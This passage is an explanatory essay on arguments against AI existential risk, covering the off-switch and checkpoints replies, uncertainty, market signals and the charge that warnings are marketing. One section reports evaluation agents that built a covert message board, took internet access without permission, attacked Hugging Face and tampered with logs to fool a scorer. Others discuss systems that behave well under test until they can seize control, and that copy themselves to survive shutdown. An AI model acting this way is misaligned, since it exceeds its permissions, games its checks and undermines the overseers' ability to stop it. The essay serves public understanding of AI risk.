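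Bioterrorism and cyberattacks require people who intend harm, so someone can fear both and reject premise 3 entirely. But an unrestrained agent that does damage nobody asked for is pursuing an aim that people did not intend, so Pinker already accepts a mild form of premise 3. He rejects the step from damaging accidents to a machine that people could not stop.

Pinker has never claimed to be certain. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* notes that *Enlightenment Now* offers no assurance against a global catastrophe. Pinker even grants in the book that one can imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and impossible to tamper with, and his answer is "don't build one". MIRI gives the same advice about superintelligence in general, but Pinker's advice assumes that the builders could tell in advance which kind of machine they were building.

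## The reply that people would notice and switch it off

Many people reject premise 4, that people could not correct or stop a superintelligence, because every AI system runs on computers, and computers stop when somebody cuts the power. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the extinction scenario in 2016 by asking whether people wouldn't notice, and then "go about turning these computers off". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and add that he seems to have changed his mind by 2023, though he was then more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting alone.

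The reply sounds stronger when a powerful state would be the one to switch the AI off. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, Lily Kuo's September 2026 report for The New York Times, described how Beijing might respond to an AI that had escaped control by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. The Communist Party has already brought the internet under its control, and it locked down whole cities during the pandemic. Many in China therefore find it almost unthinkable that the party could lose control of a technology, according to Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish account of the same report. Afra Wang, who writes about AI in Silicon Valley and technology in China, told the newspaper that the leadership can cut off a whole city's electricity at once. The news site Minval printed a longer version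 of the quotation in Russian, in which she adds that the leadership can take away people's phones and asks how anyone could persuade the party to fear something that lives in a computer.

Wang was describing how officials think, but their own statements are less relaxed. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said the same month that the country urgently needed to be on high alert for loss of control. The regulator's 2025 safety framework had already warned that AI might end up "competing with humanity for control", as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports. Xi Jinping has also mentioned "loss of control" over AI in a public speech, although the analysts in DigiChina's *Forum* doubt he meant quite what safety researchers mean by it. So the confidence Kuo found is common in China, but it isn't the whole of official policy.

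Control of the grid gives a government much more power than any company manager has, but it only helps if the government knows which city to black out. A blackout can't stop a program running on rented servers abroad, and it also hits hospitals, water pumps and the phones that officials would use to coordinate. Similarly, when the authorities locked down Wuhan in January 2020, the Covid-19 virus had already reached other countries.

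### Checkpoints on the way to a takeover

A more careful version of the objection doesn't depend on a single switch. It holds that a takeover would need many steps, and that people could interrupt any of them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, made this case in the magazine Noema in 2023. (All four authors work in AI, three at Canadian universities and one at Google, so this reply is not peculiar to non-specialists.)

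They begin with extinctions in nature. Clever species do not wipe out duller ones as a rule. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than a plant. When one species does destroy another, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes the other, or ruins its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI is in no position to do any of these:

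- People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centres. To manage without them, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.
- AI cannot hunt people unless a government gives it control of weapons.
- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

Each of these developments would take years, giving people a chance to reconsider. A superintelligence would need people until the economy could run without them, just as people need plants for oxygen, so it would presumably try to keep people alive.

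Richards and colleagues consider a machine that manipulates people into building things for it. They propose teaching the public about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies do against phishing. This is the weakest part of their case, because phishing still works after decades of such training and a machine could pay people instead of deceiving them.

Swoboda and colleagues, who also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, restate the checkpoints argument in a stricter form:

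- A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
- Those checkpoints include the five in the table below.
- At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

They largely accept that important checkpoints exist. They doubt that people could make effective use of most of those on the list.

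| Checkpoint | Verdict of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence at all | The most promising, but people must recognise the danger in advance and cooperate to forbid it |
| Giving up control of the resources it needs | Unconvincing, because it could make money on financial markets and acquire resources itself |
| Automating the whole economy | Unconvincing, because it could manipulate the economy that already exists |
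| Granting it access to weapons of mass destruction | Unconvincing, because it could break in without permission |
| Shutting it down | Unconvincing, because it would anticipate the attempt and prepare for it |

Their case against the last four depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. A machine like that wins almost by definition. The argument applies much less to a machine that is only somewhat ahead, or ahead in some skills and behind in others. It also leaves part of the Noema essay unanswered. A machine that earns money and hires people still depends on people, so it would be foolish to kill them before it could replace them.

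A machine's dependence on human workers offers less protection against losing control than against extinction. Farmers depend on their cows and keep them alive, but they don't let the cows run the farm. A machine that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them working, but not to leave them in charge. A permanent loss of human power counts as an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

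On the decision whether to build, Swoboda and colleagues offer evidence rather than a definition. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but false explanations. Agreement about which model is too dangerous would therefore be hard to reach. Nor did any leading company join the six-month pause that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works at that institute.)

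### Waiting, copying and dependence

Safety researchers' most important answer to the off-switch argument is that a dangerous system may not reveal itself until it is too late to switch off. MIRI argues that a treacherous system has reason to behave well in safety tests until it can seize control, and the same reasoning applies to checkpoints. The Noema argument leads to the same prediction, since a machine that needs human power stations should stay helpful until it no longer needs them. Meanwhile, people would take its good behavior as a reason to carry on.

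Extra checkpoints add little safety against a failure they all share. Suppose a takeover has to pass five checkpoints, and people have an even chance of stopping it at each one. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that it passes all five is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the system can look harmless at every checkpoint, so that nobody stops it. The chance of passing all five rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22 per cent. Another five checkpoints would lower it only to about 20 per cent, because a system that can look harmless would pass those too.

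But the answer assumes a system that is good at waiting. One that is worse at it would act too early and get caught, so unless AI's abilities jump suddenly, people should see some failed attempts first. This is the best reason to be confident that people would switch a dangerous system off, but it depends on them recognising the failed attempts.

The second answer is that a program can run in several places at once. Companies already run the same model in many data centres, and switching off one leaves the rest working. Hürriyet reports that in 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai found that two popular models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. Hardware limits this somewhat, because the largest models need racks of specialised chips. Only a limited number of buildings could run a copy, and most have an owner who pays for the electricity and might notice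 the extra use.

People can also come to depend on a system so much that they hesitate to stop it. A company can withdraw a chatbot for an afternoon without much harm, but switching off an AI that schedules a country's hospitals and balances its power grid does certain harm now to prevent uncertain harm later. Whoever gives the order will have to justify it, and may never be able to prove that the danger was real. Customers create this dependence by using a useful product, even if the AI does nothing to encourage it.

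### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of whether people notice and act. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents in a sealed environment, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the contacts between the two companies.

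- *Around 26 May:* During earlier training runs, an internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June:* A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and find a message board there too. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run.
- *5 July:* The agents' traffic has knocked out a shared software service overnight. Responders find that somebody has taken over the service with an administrator's powers. They take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials.
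- *7 July:* OpenAI restarts the tests. By the next day agents have a new message board and are back on the internet.
- *11 to 13 July:* Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- *16 July:* Hugging Face announces that autonomous agents have attacked it. OpenAI gets in touch about the attack, unaware that the agents are its own.
- *19 July:* OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems.
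- *20 July:* OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are one. It begins to contain the agents.

Containment began on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting and more than three weeks after the June alarm. OpenAI could have switched its agents off throughout, but it didn't do so to end the break-in because it didn't know they were breaking in. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. Its own security team detected and contained the attack, and recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*.

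The attack was large and hard to miss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board. Drawing on the findings, Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

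Schmidt was half right, because people noticed several times but didn't understand what they saw. OpenAI admits that when testing resumed, the leaders handling incidents had not grasped what the message board meant, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In the checkpoints argument's terms, 27 June was an opportunity to intervene, but the people on duty looked and let the run continue. The agents also took internet access that nobody at OpenAI had decided to give them. Swoboda and colleagues expect a far more capable system to get past the checkpoint on weapons in the same way.

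The events of 5 July raise a different problem for this reply. OpenAI took the service offline that day, and this worked for about three days. The company had trained its research model while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. The shutdown removed the board, but not whatever the model had learned from using one.

People who expect a dangerous AI to be noticed and switched off can also cite this incident. OpenAI acted within a day of understanding what was happening, and later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI 2026). It had also run the tests without its normal protections. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary settings. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning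 would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These checks are easier to pass because OpenAI already knew the outcome, but they do suggest that much of the failure was due to inattention and could be remedied by ordinary means.

None of this shows that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. These agents were far from superintelligent, and they were trying to get a test result rather than to survive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and wouldn't join in. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted that agent's name made public so that people could honour it.

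But the fact that people shut down these agents is weak evidence that they could stop a more capable system. People noticed the agents because they overloaded a shared service, which a system trying to stay hidden would avoid. Greenblatt, one of the three people who carried out the METR investigation, writes that some agents also tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating. They were trying to fool that program rather than a security team, but security teams also rely on logs.

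Almost everything the public knows about who noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the run continue, which matters more to the off-switch argument than anything the agents did in July.

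The incident did lead to some restraint. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model, which it has since released. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The response was better than the one to the 2023 letter, and it fits the expectation in the Noema article that people will react to visible warnings. But it came after the damage, and the checkpoint that Swoboda and colleagues consider most promising requires people to act before they build the dangerous system.

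OpenAI's new monitors are also to alert staff to a problem within 30 minutes, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Under that rule, the run of 27 June would have stopped unless somebody had declared the problem resolved. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, so they might well have declared the problem resolved.

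## The reply that the danger is too vague or uncertain to act on

Nobody has yet seen an AI that could end humanity, so anyone who warns of one is asking people to act on a forecast. Many non-specialists refuse without denying any particular premise. They make four different complaints, often in the same article:

- Nobody has described a specific way in which AI would kill everyone.
- Whoever predicts doom has to prove it, and nobody has.
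- People panicked about earlier technologies and were wrong.
- If the danger were real, or if the people warning of it believed their own warnings, financial markets would show it.

### The missing path to extinction

In September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned, the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote for GZERO Media that the argument for how AI will destroy the world is "vague". When challenged to be specific, Coxon had mentioned a new virus, or a hacking spree that takes down critical infrastructure. Bremmer takes both seriously but calls them "crisis risks", events that could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation. He tells readers to keep saving for retirement, and he also wants strong international regulation of AI.

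The pension advice is sound even for someone who shares Hubinger's fears, since a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years leaves a 90 per cent chance of needing the money. Bremmer's distinction between a crisis and the end of civilisation matters more. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific, but more than seven billion people would survive. Anyone who says AI will kill everyone should explain what would happen to the survivors of such a disaster.

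When asked how AI would end humanity, safety researchers often reply with a chess analogy: a weak player can foresee losing to Stockfish without foreseeing the moves. The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, forecasts results from the difference in ratings alone, without predicting any moves. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player 400 points behind can expect to score 9 per cent of the available points. At 1,000 points behind, roughly the gap between an ordinary club player and a grandmaster, the figure is about 0.3 per cent.

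The formula works because it summarises an enormous number of past games, and people have never played a superintelligence. Chess also gives both sides equal forces. A decent club player will usually beat a grandmaster who starts without a queen and a rook, and in any conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, extra skill eventually stops helping because two competent players always draw. And a chess opponent is by definition trying to beat you, whereas premise 3 is needed to establish that an AI would be working against people. So the analogy shows that a person can expect to lose without knowing how, but it doesn't show that people would lose a conflict with AI.

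### Multiplying the steps

People who do describe how AI could end humanity are told instead that their account depends on too many uncertain steps. Pinker wrote that the warnings rest on a chain of hypotheticals that "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, quoted the passage on Marginal Revolution and said his own view was not far off.

Someone can find every step of the argument likely and still find the conclusion unlikely. If the first four premises and the step from losing control to extinction are independent, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent.

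But multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. People who judge the steps one at a time can easily miss how much they have in common. Suppose all five depend on one unknown, such as how far machines can outstrip people. The answers "very far" and "not very" are equally likely, and each step has a 90 per cent chance under the first and a 10 per cent chance under the second. Taken alone, every step still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is now about 30 per cent, about ten times the earlier figure. Nearly all of that 30 per cent comes from the case where machines go very far (0.5 × 0.9⁵).

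A chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent. But this calculation can easily overstate the risk, because the routes here are not independent. They all require somebody to build a superintelligence.

The result also depends on which steps are chosen. Anyone can divide a commute into twenty steps (the alarm rings, the car starts, the bridge is open), give each a cautious 95 per cent chance, and conclude that the commuter gets to work less than two days a week. Survival can be divided up too. One way of surviving requires researchers to find an alignment method, find it in time, get every company to use it, keep it working as systems improve, and stop anyone stealing a system that lacks it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of surviving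 this way is also 33 per cent.

Pinker's charge is strongest against detailed stories, because each extra detail in a scenario like "AI 2027" makes it more vivid and less probable. But it is hard for people who warn of the danger to answer both critics, since Bremmer's complaint calls for more detail and Pinker's for less. A critic who makes both complaints should say what kind of warning, if any, they would accept.

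### Who has to prove what

According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer promised to take extreme claims about AI seriously once somebody could show him the effects today. He applies this rule, "prove, don't predict", to promises of utopia as well as to warnings. He doesn't quite follow it himself, since he also offers, as a model of proper scepticism, the prediction that current predictions about AI are very unlikely to come true.

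Courts and regulators assign the burden of proof based on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. A prosecutor has to prove guilt because jailing an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Cowen puts the burden on people who want the state to coerce others, which is a respectable principle. But AI companies would also be imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, and the rule for drugs would put the burden on those companies. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this kind of dispute "null hypothesis football", in which each side expects its starting assumption, either zero risk or danger, to stand until someone disproves it.

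Another problem with deBoer's rule is that proof of extinction would come too late to use. Alexander recalls a milder case in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence it could spread between humans, but the evidence was missing because nobody had done the study.

### Earlier panics

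Bremmer lists some technology panics that now look silly. Scribes attacked the first printing presses, newspapers feared that radio would keep children up "at the jazz rate forever", and people thought television would rot everyone's brain. He leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. None of his examples was a prediction of extinction, so their failure is weak evidence about predictions of that kind.

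A more serious version of this reply uses base rates. Alexander imagines a critic who says that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human-like species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time, so the base rate is about 100 per cent. His count is generous, since some of the older species evolved into the newer ones. He says people on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

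Even a record of harmless inventions doesn't imply that the next one carries zero risk. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, an event that has failed to happen in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. After a hundred harmless inventions, that is about 1 per cent. People could also hardly observe any other record, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count.

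People still learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. *Rock is Strong*, by the blogger Zvi, retells Alexander's story of a night guard at a pillow shop who hears noises, checks, and always finds that it was the wind. Eventually he assumes it is always the wind, which is right almost every night but makes him useless when there is a robbery.

People who warn about AI also have to answer for their earlier warnings. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discuss a passage containing the accusation that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, which turned out to be safe, and then about models trained with ten times as many. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, every model below that level will be harmless, so both sides should expect a run of harmless models. But that run does count against anyone who said those particular models were dangerous, and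 it is a reason to trust their sense of timing less now.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen makes this case most fully in a March 2023 essay, which The Free Press also published as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He writes that most Americans alive today have never lived through truly radical technological change. People at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had no real idea what was coming, he argues, and nobody does now. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

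Alexander accuses him of the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it will do. Listing a hundred possibilities (the aliens are missionaries, they want uranium, they are long dead) and giving "they kill everyone" a 1 per cent chance wouldn't help either, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and someone could get the figure below half a per cent by thinking of more.

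Cowen never quite wrote that AI will be fine, and he expects it to disrupt most of our established arrangements. He argues that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the gloomier they get, whatever the truth is, because destruction is easy to describe ("boom!") and nobody can describe in advance how millions of people will adapt. He has a point. In 1900 nobody could have listed the jobs that would replace farm work, and a careful thinker might have predicted permanent mass unemployment. This is a good reason to trust one's own gloom less, but it doesn't show how much less. It also can't justify going ahead with AI, because the claim that going ahead will turn out better than holding back is also a forecast.

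Cowen supports that forecast by arguing that, historically, fire and the printing press did more good than harm. But when a fire got out of control, it burned down one village, and people in neighbouring villages learned from it. The dispute over AI is partly about whether anyone would survive the first big failure to learn from it.

Alexander also makes a small mistake in saying that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" cannot all have a 50 per cent chance. This is the same mistake as counting scenarios, but with two scenarios instead of a hundred. His own estimate in 2023 was 33 per cent, which he says came from thinking about the question for a long time.

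Insurers can't price AI risks because the threats are new and the evidence is thin, according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. One standards body has issued a template that excludes damage by generative AI from many claims, and several big firms have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. These firms treat uncertainty as a reason to stay away. They lose little by doing so, whereas a society that stayed away from advanced AI might give up a great deal.

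### Small chances and frightening stories

The case for precautions doesn't depend on a confident forecast. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 per cent chance that all of them die comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. "Expected" means an average over the possibilities, here a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. People reason similarly when they insure their house against a fire they will probably never have.

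The 80 million measures the size of the danger, but the value of a policy depends on how much it reduces that danger. A precaution is worth taking when Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where Δ*p* is how far it lowers the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *C* is the expense and harm of the precaution. A treaty that cut the risk from 1 per cent to half a per cent would save 40 million expected lives, while a ban that everyone evaded would save none. *C* can include lives, because if advanced AI would cure major diseases, some people will die if it is delayed.

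Critics object that such reasoning would justify acting on any frightening story, since the storyteller can always make up for a tiny probability with a bigger disaster. Another Astral Codex Ten reader jokingly warned of a fleet of Vogons, the aliens in Douglas Adams's comic novels who demolish the Earth to make way for a bypass. The reader argued that the fleet may be on its way now, that rapid AI development may be our only hope, and that there is no evidence against it, then asked whether we are willing to take that chance. Invented dangers can be used to justify anything, including building AI faster, so if they all count, they cancel out.

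Unlike the Vogon threat, the AI threat is supported by evidence from outside the story. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, and some of their AI agents have already broken into systems they were supposed to leave alone. The main disagreement is over whether that evidence supports a 1 per cent chance. At one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as die on the world's roads in two or three days. The "even a 1 per cent chance" argument should persuade only people who have a reason to believe the 1 per cent. Alexander and MIRI don't depend on this argument, because they think the chance is far higher.

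### Whether worriers bet on their beliefs

The journalist Tom Chivers says he doesn't bet against the stock market because he thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, and if it kills everyone, winning the bet would be pointless. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that Chivers could keep his shares and spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on out-of-the-money puts. These give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price below today's, so they are cheap and pay off if prices fall far enough. Cowen says that in many bad scenarios, lesser catastrophes would come first, and the owner could cash in then. He suspects that worriers don't buy puts because deep down they don't expect things to get that bad.

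This is a fair challenge to people who expect visible disasters first, but it has less force against those who expect an economic boom or an AI that behaves well until it can win. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, Shapira (2026) describes an "Icarus curve", on which AI is the best thing that ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to people. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about safety is mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". They expect AI to transform the economy and think it has some chance of killing everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. Still, Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

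*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan gave a pessimist, Greg Colburn, $250 up front. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation. Leaving interest aside, a pessimist should expect to gain from this bet only if he puts the chance of doom by then above 50 per cent. Hubinger's figure is far below that, so he could decline the bet without contradicting his own estimate. Caplan also says that sincere doomers would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, but someone with a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the loan has good reason not to.

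In any case, catching the worriers in bad faith would say something about them and nothing about what AI will do.

### What prices would show

Market prices reflect the beliefs of many more people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the place to look is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect to die soon see little point in saving. People who expect to be rich soon don't need to save. Either way lenders become scarce and rates rise. In the textbook version,

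*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

If every investor shared Hubinger's fear, *h* would be about 1 per cent and rates would be about one percentage point higher. A 90 per cent chance of extinction over the same ten years would add more than 20 points. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the 30-year real rate in May 2023 as 1.6 per cent, and treats low rates as evidence that such AI is not close. In *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation*, Etzioni (2026) put the real yield on inflation-protected US government bonds at about 2 per cent. So investors as a group clearly don't think extinction within a decade is nearly certain. A one-point rise from a fear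 like Hubinger's would be much harder to spot, because inflation fears and government borrowing can move rates by as much. Shapira has an answer to Cowen on share prices, but concedes the point about interest rates under the heading "Where Cowen Has Me".

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) provide the best evidence on how investors react to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. This is puzzling, because fear and hope should both have pushed yields up.

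On a simple model, this means the average release lowered either the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points or expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points. An "extreme outcome" here is either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Bonds are useless to their owners in either case, so we cannot tell "doom" from "bliss" by looking at bond prices, as Andrews and Farboodi showed in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

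The theory may also be wrong about which way interest rates would move. The economist Caleb Maresca has a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that this could happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less. Yet in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save heavily to get a share of future AI labour, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. Because these models differ so much, almost any interest rate is compatible with investors taking AI seriously. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall after the release of closed models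 but rise after the release of models anyone can download, so different kinds of news may also offset each other.

Share prices are harder still to interpret. If a company pays out all its profits, its shares should cost about 1/(*d* + *h* − *g*) times its yearly earnings, where *d* is the return investors would demand if extinction were impossible and *g* is now the growth of profits. With *d* at 7 per cent, *g* at 2 and no extinction risk, that is 20 times earnings. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction lowers it to about 17. If the same technology adds a point to growth, the price returns to 20 times earnings and no longer shows the fear of extinction. Shapira says that his own "doomer" valuation is also 20 times earnings, the same as the main US share index. High prices might even be a sign of fear. In Chen (2026), *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that AI agents wrote to a human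 economist's specification, investors pay extra for AI shares as insurance against AI taking their incomes.

There is also reason to expect markets to be bad at estimating the risk of extinction. Markets gather information because traders profit from being right, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet on extinction, so a trader who worked out the true probability would gain little by trading on it. Markets can be slow to react even to disasters that people survive and can profit from predicting. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after the authorities locked down Wuhan.

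## The reply that the warning is a sales pitch or a distraction

Some analysts of AI companies think that warnings of extinction are good for business. In the week Coxon left Anthropic, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an analyst at the ratings agency S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and the analyst said "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, because governments and businesses that fear powerful AI will have to buy AI to defend themselves, when such spending used to be optional.

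Many non-specialists conclude that the warnings are a sales pitch. Others complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes both charges. These charges concern whom to believe and what to work on. They give no reason to think that people can't build a superintelligence or that they could control one, so they do little to rebut premises 1 to 4.

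### What the companies might gain

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, answers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which they can justify only with an enormously powerful product. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. He calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not", and grants that the risks can be real.

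Critics have suggested several other gains:

- Doomsday arguments help the companies recruit "certain types of folks", according to Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).
- Admitting a weakness makes a speaker more persuasive, especially to sceptical listeners. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces this finding to studies from the 1940s.
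- A slower race would suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*.
- It would also hold back Chinese and open-source competitors. The investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the American housing crash, makes this charge in Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*.
- New rules might replace liability under existing laws. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls this "a ploy for regulatory capture", as Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports.

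Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen without bribery, because a rule with a fixed cost already favours big companies. A safety audit that costs 20 million dollars would take 0.02 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns 100 billion, and 40 per cent of the revenue of one that earns 50 million. This is a good reason to read a company's draft law closely, and perhaps to exempt small firms, but not to think that the big companies' models are safe.

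The suggested gains partly conflict. A company about to sell shares wants investors to expect rapid growth, which a slowdown threatens. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026 because the current focus on safety makes this an "ill-advised moment". Burry counts the delay as further evidence of self-interest, since it gives the company more time and makes its technology sound more formidable. But a theory that counts both a coming share sale and a postponed one as signs of salesmanship predicts very little.

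The warnings also create problems for the companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. It concludes that if this is marketing, it is "a massive failure". The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors fear the White House will respond by taking a share of the company. In April 2026 a Straits Times columnist thought that extinction talk had gone out of fashion among executives, who were now warning about jobs and cyberattacks instead. That would be an odd change if extinction were their best sales pitch.

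### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters when we are asked to take their word for something. We should treat a warning as evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as people say. An expert with nothing to gain then warns you about it, and you think this expert would have a 60 per cent chance of speaking up if the danger were real and a 10 per cent chance if it weren't. Your estimate should rise to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent. If the speaker is instead an executive who gains from sounding alarmed, and those chances are 80 and 60 per cent, your estimate should rise only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13 per cent. If the executive is equally likely to give the warning either way, your estimate should stay at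 10 per cent.

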